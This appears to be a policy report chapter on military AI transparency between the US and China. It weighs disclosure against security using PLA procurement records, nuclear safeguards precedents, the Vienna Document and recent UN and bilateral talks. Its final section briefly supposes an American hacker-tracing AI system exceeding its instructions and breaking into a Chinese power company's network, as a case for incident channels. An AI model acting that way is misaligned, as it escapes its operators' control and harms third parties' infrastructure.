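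Award notices, unlike requests, identify who won the contracts. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 of them from the same two years and identified 1,560 organisations that had won at least one AI-related contract. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties still led. However, an award does not prove delivery. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a supplier, Sitonholy, that won a contract worth about $117,000 in 2022 to supply data-processing accelerators to a military unit in Guangdong, but the records don't show whether it delivered them.

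The notices show what the PLA wants to buy but very little about the rules for using it. An American admiral who reads a request for ship-tracking software learns that the PLA wants to find his ships, but not whether an officer would have to approve an attack on them. The American record on autonomous weapons is close to the reverse. Anyone can read the approval procedure in Directive 3000.09, but the Pentagon won't name the weapons that have been through it.

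### Tighter access to Chinese sources

Foreigners can now read less about China's military. In February 2025 the CAC issued rules against spreading undisclosed military information online, including information about weapons tests, exercises and the organisation of units. In *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, Morris (2026) expects the rules to reduce the available material further. Morris adds that *China Military Science*, one of the two most authoritative PLA journals, no longer appears to be open to the public, and that the PLA withdrew access to its navy and air force newspapers several years ago. The best available textbook on how the PLA would fight a campaign dates from 2006.

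Outsiders can still read some procurement records. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, draws on Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips for about $1.7 million, and C4ADS argues that the buyers' academic status obscured ties to the military. Outsiders can learn more from such purchases about the hardware than about its end use. SecurityWeek reports that other researchers have studied the PLA's bans on suppliers that broke its procurement rules. Several of these suppliers train or serve military cyber units, so the ban notices can also help outsiders identify who supports Chinese cyber operations.

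### What China says about its military AI

China publicly accepts that military AI could cause a war by mistake. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper that lists "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and the loss of mutual trust among the risks. In its latest arms control white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, November 2025), the government promises that people will bear ultimate responsibility, that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control", and that China will not join an AI arms race.

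These promises give a rival little reason to change its estimate, since almost any government would make them. They don't specify who approves a new weapon, what tests it must pass or how long an officer has to reject a machine's advice. On nuclear weapons, the white paper describes a highly centralised command under the Central Military Commission and better early warning and rapid response. The passage doesn't mention AI, so a rival can't learn from it whether AI has any part in the warning system. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, expected the white paper to disappoint readers who wanted more detail about the nuclear arsenal, but thought such detail had never been likely.

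The white paper also criticizes the United States, which it calls "a certain country", for deploying missiles in Asia, keeping a huge nuclear stockpile, breaking off arms agreements and carrying out cyberattacks on other countries' infrastructure. It does not criticize American secrecy about AI. The Fudan University article on Trump's June 2026 memo and China Daily's report on the Anthropic dispute likewise dealt with what Americans had already made public.

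This counts somewhat against the central claim, because Chinese officials seem more troubled by weapons and policies they can see than by undisclosed software. They may also have a tactical reason not to complain about secrecy, since Washington could make the same complaint about them. Some Chinese experts do discuss which uses of AI in national security are acceptable. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* includes a Chinese perspective on this question alongside an American one.

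### The asymmetry objection

If the United States published a full list of its military AI tasks and China published nothing, Chinese planners would learn where American forces depend on software and could prepare to deceive it. American planners would learn nothing about the PLA, and American diplomats would have given away information they might have traded. This is the asymmetry objection to unilateral openness. It adds a question of fairness to the trade-off between transparency and security, which exists even when both sides disclose.

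The PLA's notices are a real example, although here China was the more open side, publishing them to attract commercial suppliers. Probasco and her colleagues then advised the United States to invest in deception and other defences against the sensors the PLA had asked for. In April 2026, as a House committee prepared to discuss export bills, McFaul and Bresnick used the notices to argue for keeping advanced chips from China in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that publishing the notices had helped the United States.

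In a simple model of disclosure with hypothetical values, let *r* be the value to a state of having a calmer rival, *c* the harm from what the rival learns, and *g* the value of what the rival discloses in return. A state that discloses alone gets *r* − *c*. If both disclose, each gets *r* − *c* + *g*.

| What states disclose | *r* | *c* | *g* | One discloses alone | Both disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
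| Detailed records of military AI | 4 | 6 | 3 | −2 | +1 |
| Rules for using it | 2 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +2 |

When the information is detailed records, both states gain if both disclose, but a state does even better, with a payoff of 3, if it keeps quiet while the other discloses. Neither wants to go first, so the objection is right about this kind of information. When the states disclose only their rules, each gains by disclosing whether or not its rival does.

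### Replies to the objection

**Reciprocal exchange** adds *g* to the calculation. Two states can swap information in small steps, and each can stop if the other does. China already accepts narrow exchanges of this kind. It has an agreement with Russia on notifying each other of missile launches, and it warned some countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Lonergan sees the AI contacts that Washington and Beijing began in 2026 as similar voluntary confidence-building measures, with no means of enforcement.

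However, an equal exchange may harm one state more than the other. A state that thinks itself weaker has more reason to hide its weaknesses, so its *c* is higher. The PLA's many requests for submarine detection suggest one such weakness. The State Council Information Office insists that nuclear transparency be voluntary and take account of each country's security environment, which in practice lets China decide how much transparency is fair.

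**Disclosing only the rules** lowers *c*. The white paper argues that for nuclear weapons "transparency in intentions and policies" matters most. A Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09 would fit that preference without describing any weapon. The Pentagon has published its directive since 2012, through several changes of administration, which suggests that American officials thought the drawbacks of disclosure were acceptable.

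Even if China published a rule identical to an American one, the Chinese rule would probably reassure Washington less than the American rule reassures Beijing. When an American agency ignores its rules, a court case, a congressional hearing or a leak may expose it, but a foreign government has much less chance of learning that a PLA unit broke a rule.

China's interest in not being misread makes *r* larger than it first appears. Morris has taken part in war games in which colleagues playing China argued for attacking civilians early or even launching nuclear weapons first. He thinks they were imagining what Americans would do in China's place, since PLA texts describe a more cautious approach. If American commanders made the same mistake in their plans, China would bear much of the danger, so it has a reason to explain itself even if it gets nothing in return.

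The United States has a similar interest. Some of the PLA's requests were for software that would interpret world events from news and government sources. Such software could use American rules on military AI if the government published them. Otherwise it would have to rely on press reports and rumour.

Morris does not claim that new PLA texts would end the security dilemma, and he accepts that classified intelligence fills some of the gaps. Accurate information about the PLA's plans can also be alarming. The procurement notices gave Americans a better picture of them, and they responded by recommending countermeasures. China would probably benefit from publishing a rule that an officer must approve every attack if the PLA has one, but it has good reason to stay silent if the PLA doesn't.

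## How nuclear safeguards handled a national-security exclusion

Governments created international nuclear inspections so that states could trust one another, but the inspection rules also exempt national security. That makes the rules a useful comparison for AI transparency laws, which legislators wrote mainly for domestic readers.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the nuclear inspections known as safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. These members report how much uranium and plutonium they hold and where they keep it. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material and put seals and cameras on stores, because any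 missing material may have gone into a bomb.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had secretly pursued nuclear weapons, partly at sites near the buildings they had been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol to help inspectors detect such hidden work. States that adopt it declare more of their nuclear industry, including equipment factories and research, and admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

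### Why the United States accepted inspections

The treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to accept them on American civilian facilities because countries such as Germany and Japan feared that inspections would cost their nuclear industries money and might expose trade secrets, while American competitors avoided both. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) calls the offer critical to winning those countries over. The resulting agreement took effect in December 1980. The United States signed an Additional Protocol on 12 June 1998 for similar reasons.

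Nobody expected inspectors to find a secret American bomb programme, since the United States openly has nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today reported that Susan Burk, a State Department official, told senators in 2004 that the inspections served a "political purpose" by showing American support for the system. The inspections were meant to reassure countries without nuclear weapons that the rules were fair. Washington and Moscow relied on separate treaties for reassurance about each other's arsenals. New START, the last of these treaties to limit their warheads, expired in February 2026.

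### The exclusion and who may invoke it

Article 1.b of the American protocol lets the United States refuse to apply it whenever inspectors would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to related places and information. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) notes that Washington can do this alone, without having to justify it to the IAEA. Within the government, the department whose secrets are at stake decides. Mark Esper, then a Pentagon official and later defence secretary, told senators that the government could keep inspectors out "anytime, anyplace".

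The Pentagon applies the exclusion very broadly. Under the US Department of Defense's *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019), it declares none of its own activities. It also reviews what other departments and private companies plan to declare, and removes any civilian site close enough to a military one to give inspectors access. Reviewers must exclude a site until they have enough information to judge it. Contractors are a partial exception. When one has something to report, the Pentagon's contracting rules (DFARS) require the programme manager either to assess how inspectors could safely visit or to justify the exclusion in writing to an American office, not the IAEA.

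The Senate approved the protocol on 31 March 2004 with two conditions, both intended to protect secrets. Before completing ratification, the president had to certify that within 180 days of it, rules for using the exclusion would be in force and staff at sensitive declared sites would have counterintelligence training. He also had to certify that officials would assess, by the same deadline, what inspectors might learn at each vulnerable site.

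The Senate added eight "understandings", one of which covers changes to the list of declared sites. Congress has 60 days to block an addition. If the president removes a site because of its national security significance, he must explain the removal to Congress before telling the IAEA. By contrast, when an American AI system becomes a national security system and drops out of the public inventory, nobody has to tell the public that it was removed or why.

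### How managed access works

The government can also let inspectors in but control what they see. Article 1.c allows this managed access for national security reasons. Countries without nuclear weapons may use managed access only for other reasons, such as maintaining safety or protecting trade secrets and information that could help someone build a bomb.

Suppose a government laboratory does civilian reactor research in one wing and weapons work in the next. Before a visit, staff can clear papers from desks, cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. They can limit inspectors to taking samples relevant to the purpose of the visit and, in exceptional cases, let only one inspector into a room. The inspectors can still check that the civilian wing matches its declaration.

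The Pentagon's instruction tells officials to use managed access as far as possible and to apply the exclusion only where managed access would not protect the secret. This helps inspectors mostly at civilian sites with some military connection, because the Pentagon does not declare its own sites. The Senate committee also reported that the United States would not let the IAEA take environmental samples at current or former weapons plants. Traces in the dust there could presumably reveal something about the weapons.

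### What inspectors saw in practice

The protocol took effect on 6 January 2009, and President Obama sent Congress the first draft declaration four months later. The IAEA treated the draft as highly confidential, although the American government considered it unclassified (Obama, 2009). It soon became public by accident, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2009). Officials had already screened it for national security, so the release probably did little damage. IPFM, a group of independent nuclear experts, calls on other states to let the IAEA publish their lists too in *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017). Such lists would show outsiders more civilian sites but still omit military ones.

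The IAEA has inspected few of the American facilities open to it. About 300 were eligible as of 2017, and it had inspected roughly 20 of them since 1981, according to White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. Only one, a plutonium store in South Carolina, was then under full safeguards, and the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards* described the same situation in December 2020. Joe Biden, then a senator, called the 1980 agreement "more symbolic than real" in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), and said the IAEA had applied safeguards to only four commercial facilities until 1994. That figure seems too low, since White-Horton and Lane count 209 inspections at 14 facilities by 1990, but he was right that the number was small.

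The IAEA has little reason to spend more of its budget in a country that is allowed to have nuclear weapons. The NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* explains that the IAEA usually picks facilities that are involved in international commerce, where it can learn techniques to use elsewhere, or that the American government asks it to inspect.

Russia and China promised less than the United States. Uribe and colleagues found that both countries had removed the articles on short-notice inspections from their protocols and declared only activities connected with countries that lack nuclear weapons. Russia can also refuse to apply its protocol whenever its "national interest" is at risk, an even broader exemption than the American one. Uribe and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, praise the American protocol as the most complete. But its broader promises did not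 put more facilities under safeguards. In 2019 the IAEA had three under safeguards in China and one in the United States, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

The American case supports the central claim, because even in a system designed to reassure, the United States disclosed its power stations but excluded its nuclear weapons work. The system has lasted anyway because it mainly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

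### Paragraph 14 and military reactors

Countries without nuclear weapons have no general national-security exclusion. But the treaty bans them only from making nuclear explosives, so they may still use a reactor to drive a warship. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, published in 1972, sets out how a state can take nuclear material out of safeguards for such a purpose:

1. The state notifies the IAEA of the activity.
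2. It gives assurances that the activity breaks no earlier promise to use the material only peacefully, and that the material will not go into nuclear explosives while safeguards are off.
3. It makes an arrangement with the IAEA that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
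4. Safeguards return as soon as the material goes back to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA must agree to the timing and the reporting, but it does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it, so a navy can keep its reactor design and patrol routes secret. The IAEA still knows that an exemption is in use and how much material it covers, which is much more than it knows about the activities the United States excludes.

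No state had used the procedure when Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help under the AUKUS partnership. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, but American and British naval reactors use uranium enriched enough for a bomb. One load of fuel can last for decades, and inspectors can't easily check it inside a sealed reactor on a submarine at sea. Brazil, which is building its own nuclear-powered submarine, will use similar "special procedures" under a safeguards agreement that also involves Argentina and ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency.

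### The dispute over the submarines

Critics worry that if Australia gets a loose arrangement, a later government could cite it as a precedent while taking material out of safeguards for a bomb. An InDepthNews article (2025) mentions Japan and South Korea as countries that might want nuclear-powered submarines next. It argues that such arrangements matter to every member of the treaty, and accuses the AUKUS partners of initially trying to set the standard by themselves.

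The partners reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that Article 14 of Australia's agreement, which follows the model paragraph, exists for this purpose. Australia has also defended private negotiation, in which it has an obvious interest. In March 2026 the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna told the IAEA's board that the agency has clear authority to negotiate "in-confidence" with individual states. The mission supported the same right for Brazil in its statement on that country, *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*.

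Negotiators can discuss a submarine more frankly in private, but other states can't judge a precedent they are not allowed to read. The partners have agreed to two checks against a hidden deal. No nuclear material can go to Australia until the arrangement is in place, and the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna says the finished text will go to the board for "appropriate action". That phrase doesn't specify whether the board could reject the text. The IAEA (2023) was also discussing voluntary transparency measures with Australia.

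In the UK government's *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors September 2025* (2025), the AUKUS partners complained that "one member state" kept trying to put the issue on the agenda. They did not name the state, but China has been the most persistent critic. A rival objecting to a military exemption fits the central claim, but China's motives are harder to judge. It may be using the safeguards dispute to oppose the submarines themselves, since it would face them in the Pacific even if inspectors could account for all their fuel.

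The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) reported that talks were continuing in June 2026, after another round in Australia that March. Neither Australia nor Brazil appeared to have a finished arrangement by early December.

### The Vienna Document

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 members, including the United States and Russia. Under its Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, governments send military information directly to each other, including to likely enemies. They need not publish it, so a Russian officer could read details of the German army that were unavailable to German voters. Every year, governments exchange data on their forces, major weapons and defence plans. They also announce large exercises in advance and accept some inspections.

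*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes extending the Vienna Document's information exchanges to AI. States could add AI spending, research and new doctrine to the defence plans they already share, and explain them at the OSCE's existing seminars for senior officers. If a drone's navigation software failed and sent it across a border, the government responsible could use the document's procedure for hazardous incidents to explain what happened. A state could also demonstrate how a new armoured vehicle uses AI to choose a route without handing over the software.

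Miotto argues that a neighbour may care less about how well a border drone's software works than about why the drone is there. He expects states to refuse inspections of software, so he concentrates on the vehicles and aircraft that carry it. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) separates confidence-building measures into those that deal with capabilities, such as data exchanges, and those that deal with behaviour, such as hotlines. Miotto's incident procedure deals with behaviour and would work even if nobody could inspect the AI.

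The proposal has a precedent in cybersecurity. Between 2013 and 2016, OSCE members adopted 16 voluntary measures, including exchanges of information on cyber doctrine. But neither the Vienna Document nor Miotto covers warships or nuclear command. A rival that watched a demonstration of how a vehicle navigates would also learn nothing about how it picks targets.

A larger problem is that the exchanges depend on political will. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near its border. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later. It has since reportedly stopped supplying its yearly data. OSCE bodies held formal talks on military AI from 2019 to 2021 but have not resumed them, and Miotto thinks an update to the document is unlikely soon. Other states could still learn something from Russia's silence in 2022 because Russia had agreed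 in advance to answer such questions, whereas nobody would have expected a reply under a law that exempts military activity.

### What could carry over to AI

| Arrangement | Who receives the information | What it covers on the military side | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Additional Protocol | The IAEA, in confidence | Nothing the government excludes | Anything of "direct national security significance" |
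| Paragraph 14 | The IAEA, in confidence | The activity's existence, the amount of material, the terms for the return of safeguards | How the military uses the material |
| Vienna Document | All member governments | Forces, major weapons, plans and large exercises | Warships, nuclear command |

The easiest feature to copy is paragraph 14's notification. A defence ministry that took a model from a civilian register for military work could notify an independent body, without describing the task, and report the number of such exemptions each year. It could also give an assurance that the model has no part in launching nuclear weapons. An enemy would learn very little from this, and a rival only slightly more at first, as with any general promise. But if evidence later showed that the assurance was false, the state would have broken a specific commitment, which is harder to explain away than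 silence.

AI laws could also limit how long an exemption lasts. Under paragraph 14, safeguards stop only while the material is in the military activity. A similar rule for AI would put a system back on the register when the military stopped using it. The American exclusion shows that a limit achieves little when the state that benefits from the exemption alone decides what it covers.

A third party could check one narrow fact, as inspectors did with Soviet missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which a 1987 treaty banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, without opening a warhead. For nuclear command, the equivalent might be a physical switch that only an officer can close. An inspector could confirm that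 the switch existed and that no launch signal could bypass it, without reading any software. The state would still have to reveal part of its launch system, and even that might be too great a security risk.

Staff can log off their computers before a nuclear inspection because the inspectors have come to look at uranium, but most military AI can't be protected this way because inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that independent experts can repeat, and that no method of examining an AI system yet gives evidence that all experts would accept.

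A still more basic difficulty is that AI models, unlike uranium, can be copied. Suppose, for illustration, that a state takes 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of safeguards for a submarine. When the fuel comes back, inspectors can estimate how much the reactor should have burned and look for a shortfall. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form as roughly enough for one bomb, so it knows how large a gap to worry about. But if an army declares a model that it uses to schedule truck repairs, it can copy the file to a targeting unit and leave the declared copy in the repair depot. A digital fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered the declared copy, but could not prove that no second copy existed.

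Inspectors could count the chips that run AI because the chips are physical. A count would measure an army's computing power but would not show what the army uses it for.

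## What states tell each other: UN processes, military AI declarations and US-China talks

Governments can exchange information about military AI even when their laws require no disclosure. Since 2023 they have discussed military AI at the United Nations, at summits, and in talks between the United States and China. They have made several promises about uses that domestic laws exempt, but have told each other little in public about what their armies do.

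### The UN's civilian AI bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed, without a vote, on the terms for two new bodies. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. In the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments, companies and others compare policies. The mandates of both bodies cover only non-military AI, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

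This limit works much like the scope exclusion in the EU AI Act. The panel could report that a general-purpose model can plan a cyberattack, but not how an army uses it. Removing the limit alone would not help a rival much, because the panel assesses scientific evidence and can't make governments report anything.

The limit probably made agreement easier. Later that year, the United States and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI. The United States has also rejected the civilian Dialogue, arguing that global governance of AI would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments.

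### The UN's military track

In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. According to Bruun and colleagues, many of the 31 wanted rules based on how armies use AI rather than on the technology. Many contributors thought the risks were greatest when AI supports decisions to use force. States also named transparency and confidence-building measures among 11 priorities for future talks.

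These replies support the idea that end use matters to governments. But they are opinions from a self-selected minority of states, and a state could reply without mentioning any system it owns.

The General Assembly returned to the subject in December 2025 and voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The exchanges were meant for sharing views on Guterres's report, so governments did not have to bring new information. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that month that military AI could cause miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control. China had already promised as much in its 2025 white paper.

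Talks on autonomous weapons are older and more detailed. A group of government experts has met since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms. The group's current mandate ends in 2026. Most of its members now accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagree about whether the law already requires such control, and the United States says it does not.

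States also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets by themselves. Most other states would leave out "identify", because they think selecting a target already includes identifying it. Until they agree, a government could truthfully deny having autonomous weapons under one definition while owning some under another.

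### Declarations on military AI

The United States led the first large declaration on military AI, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department published the final text in November 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not legally binding, but endorsing states say they will review the legality of their military AI, test it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

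They also pledge to release "appropriate information" about how they carry this out. Each state decides what is appropriate, and no office collects what they release. An early version from February 2023 called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. The final text dropped that line, but Biden's 2024 framework for national security systems included a similar one.

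The declaration's status is unclear. Guterres still listed it among current initiatives in his June 2025 report, but the United States has since voted against the UN resolution on military AI. The declaration is non-binding and has no withdrawal procedure, so other states can't easily tell whether the United States still follows it.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, and the United States and China were not among them. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's text in 2024. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, cites a UN researcher who said some governments were uncomfortable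 endorsing more concrete policies. Others hesitated because of tensions between Washington and its European allies, so the drop in support does not only reflect how much states want to keep secret.

Under one of the 20 principles, states share information on how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", so even a declaration about military AI has a national-security exemption. The principle covers oversight rules but not weapons data, which is roughly what supporters of openness recommend. However, the exemption allows a state to withhold the rules too.

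| Process | What states are to disclose | What they have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nothing about military AI | Nothing about military AI |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Their endorsement, and "appropriate information" on carrying it out | Endorsements; no common record of the rest |
| UN resolution, 2024 | Their views on military AI | Views from 31 member states |
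| UN resolution, 2025 | More views, at the exchanges in Geneva | Statements of position |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | Their oversight arrangements, if security allows | No public reports appear to have followed |

States have been somewhat more open in smaller meetings. Before the A Coruña summit, the hosts held five regional consultations with help from UNIDIR. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports that governments used them to share national strategies and good practices in buying AI and reviewing its legality. Participants also wanted neutral channels for building trust. But the meetings grouped countries by region, and the United States joined the European one, so they did little to bring Washington together with rivals in Asia.

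### US-China talks from 2024 to September 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings describes the meeting as a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss military applications, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because China treated the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

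In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments accepted this wording, which directly addresses the use of AI that rivals fear most. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 summit, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

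The sentence covers only the final decision, which RSIS, a research school in Singapore, distinguishes from the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command and communications. A president who orders a launch because an AI system has wrongly reported incoming missiles is still in control of the decision. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavski, 2025) therefore recommends that states specify how much human control they mean and limit AI in related systems. A complete ban on AI in those systems seems unlikely. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls one unrealistic and argues for limits that both sides can accept.

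The Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration in 2025. At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports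 that the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The two countries agreed to create these channels but published no list of what they would disclose through them. They also did not define an AI incident, so the term might cover a stolen model, a crashed drone and an unauthorised cyberattack, or only one of them. Expectations for the summit had been low, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that it ended without a formal AI agreement. The consultant Paul Triolo expects the first talks to settle basic terms at most, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

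### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this agreement in a written statement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control.

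The table compares the American and Chinese accounts of the two autumn meetings. The American wording for September comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as Lonergan quotes it, and the wording for November comes from Bessent's interview.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
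| September: subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| September: next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| September: incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| November: what humans should control | Military decisions | AI in general |
| November: who accepted this | Both presidents | Xi, speaking about what both countries should do |
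| November: nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| November: form | A television interview | A state news agency's report |

The September accounts match closely except for the name of the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list published the same day still used "AI". The difference is small and may only reflect China's usual vocabulary. But the White House seems to have overstated what China had agreed to on a point anyone could check, which is a reason for caution about Bessent's account of Shenzhen.

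The November accounts do not contradict each other. Keeping all AI under human control would include military AI, and Xinhua may have left out part of a private conversation. But China has not publicly confirmed the specific promise, so nobody could fairly accuse it of breaking its word if a Chinese weapon later acted without human control.

Bessent's wording also varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes him first on "any military decisions", then on AI not being autonomous for "major military actions". The first wording would cover much more than the second.

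| Example | If it covers "any military decisions" | If it covers only "major military actions" |
|---|---|---|
| Software launches a nuclear weapon by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A drone finds and attacks a single tank by itself | Forbidden on a strict reading | Probably allowed |
| Software answers a cyberattack by disabling a foreign server | Forbidden on a strict reading | Depends on what "major" means |
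| An officer approves a list of targets after 20 seconds | Allowed | Allowed |
| An AI warning system advises a president to launch | Allowed | Allowed |

The strict reading would require the United States to change its policy, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after senior review. The United States has announced no such change, so the narrower reading is more plausible, but it does not cover most of the weapons that worry a rival. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

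### What a promise without evidence can do

The Lima and Shenzhen promises resemble the general promise in the earlier worked example, so they should barely change a rival's estimate. Neither gives the other country anything to inspect, and defining what they cover is harder than making them.

Two developments weaken these promises further. In June 2026 Trump withdrew the American rules that had required a human in nuclear decisions. In September China's Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. These developments show that each government is expanding its use of military AI while its leaders talk about control, though they don't show that either intends to break its promise.

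Even a bare promise gives officials in both countries a sentence to cite when they argue against a dangerous project. A general who wants to automate a launch system would have to explain why the president's statement doesn't apply. Negotiators can also start from the Lima sentence and discuss what "control" means without first debating whether humans should have it.

A specific promise can be more useful to other states than a vague one, because later evidence could prove it false. Suppose China promised that an officer would approve every attack by an armed drone, and a captured drone turned out to have no radio link through which anyone could have approved its last attack. Other states would have good reason to doubt China's next promise. The same drone would not show that China had broken a promise to keep AI "under human control", since China could reply that an officer had decided where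 to send it.

When American and Chinese leaders talk about AI, they return to nuclear weapons and military decisions, which domestic transparency laws exempt. They also worry about AI capabilities. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, links the rise in high-level concern to Anthropic's release of Mythos in April, which showed what a commercial model could do in a cyberattack. Bessent complained in November about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Both concerns arose from models built by private companies, and neither government needed a register of the other's military AI to become concerned.

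### Why a private channel may suit exempted uses

A public register gives the same information to a rival, to terrorists and to every other foreign army. A private channel lets a government choose who receives the information and when. States already share information about conventional forces in Europe this way under the Vienna Document. Governments can also make each disclosure depend on getting one in return, which partly answers the asymmetry objection.

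Another advantage of an incident channel is that the state receiving a message may be able to check it. If an American AI system built to trace hackers went beyond its instructions and entered the network of a Chinese power company, a register entry for "network defence software" would not help Chinese officials decide whether an attack had begun. American officials could use the channel to tell them that the intrusion was unauthorised, which computers were affected and when the system had been shut down. Chinese engineers could then check those computers to see whether the intrusion had stopped.

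The United States would reveal something about one tool but nothing about the rest of its cyber forces. The transparency-security trade-off is milder here because the two governments only need to discuss an event that one of them has already noticed.

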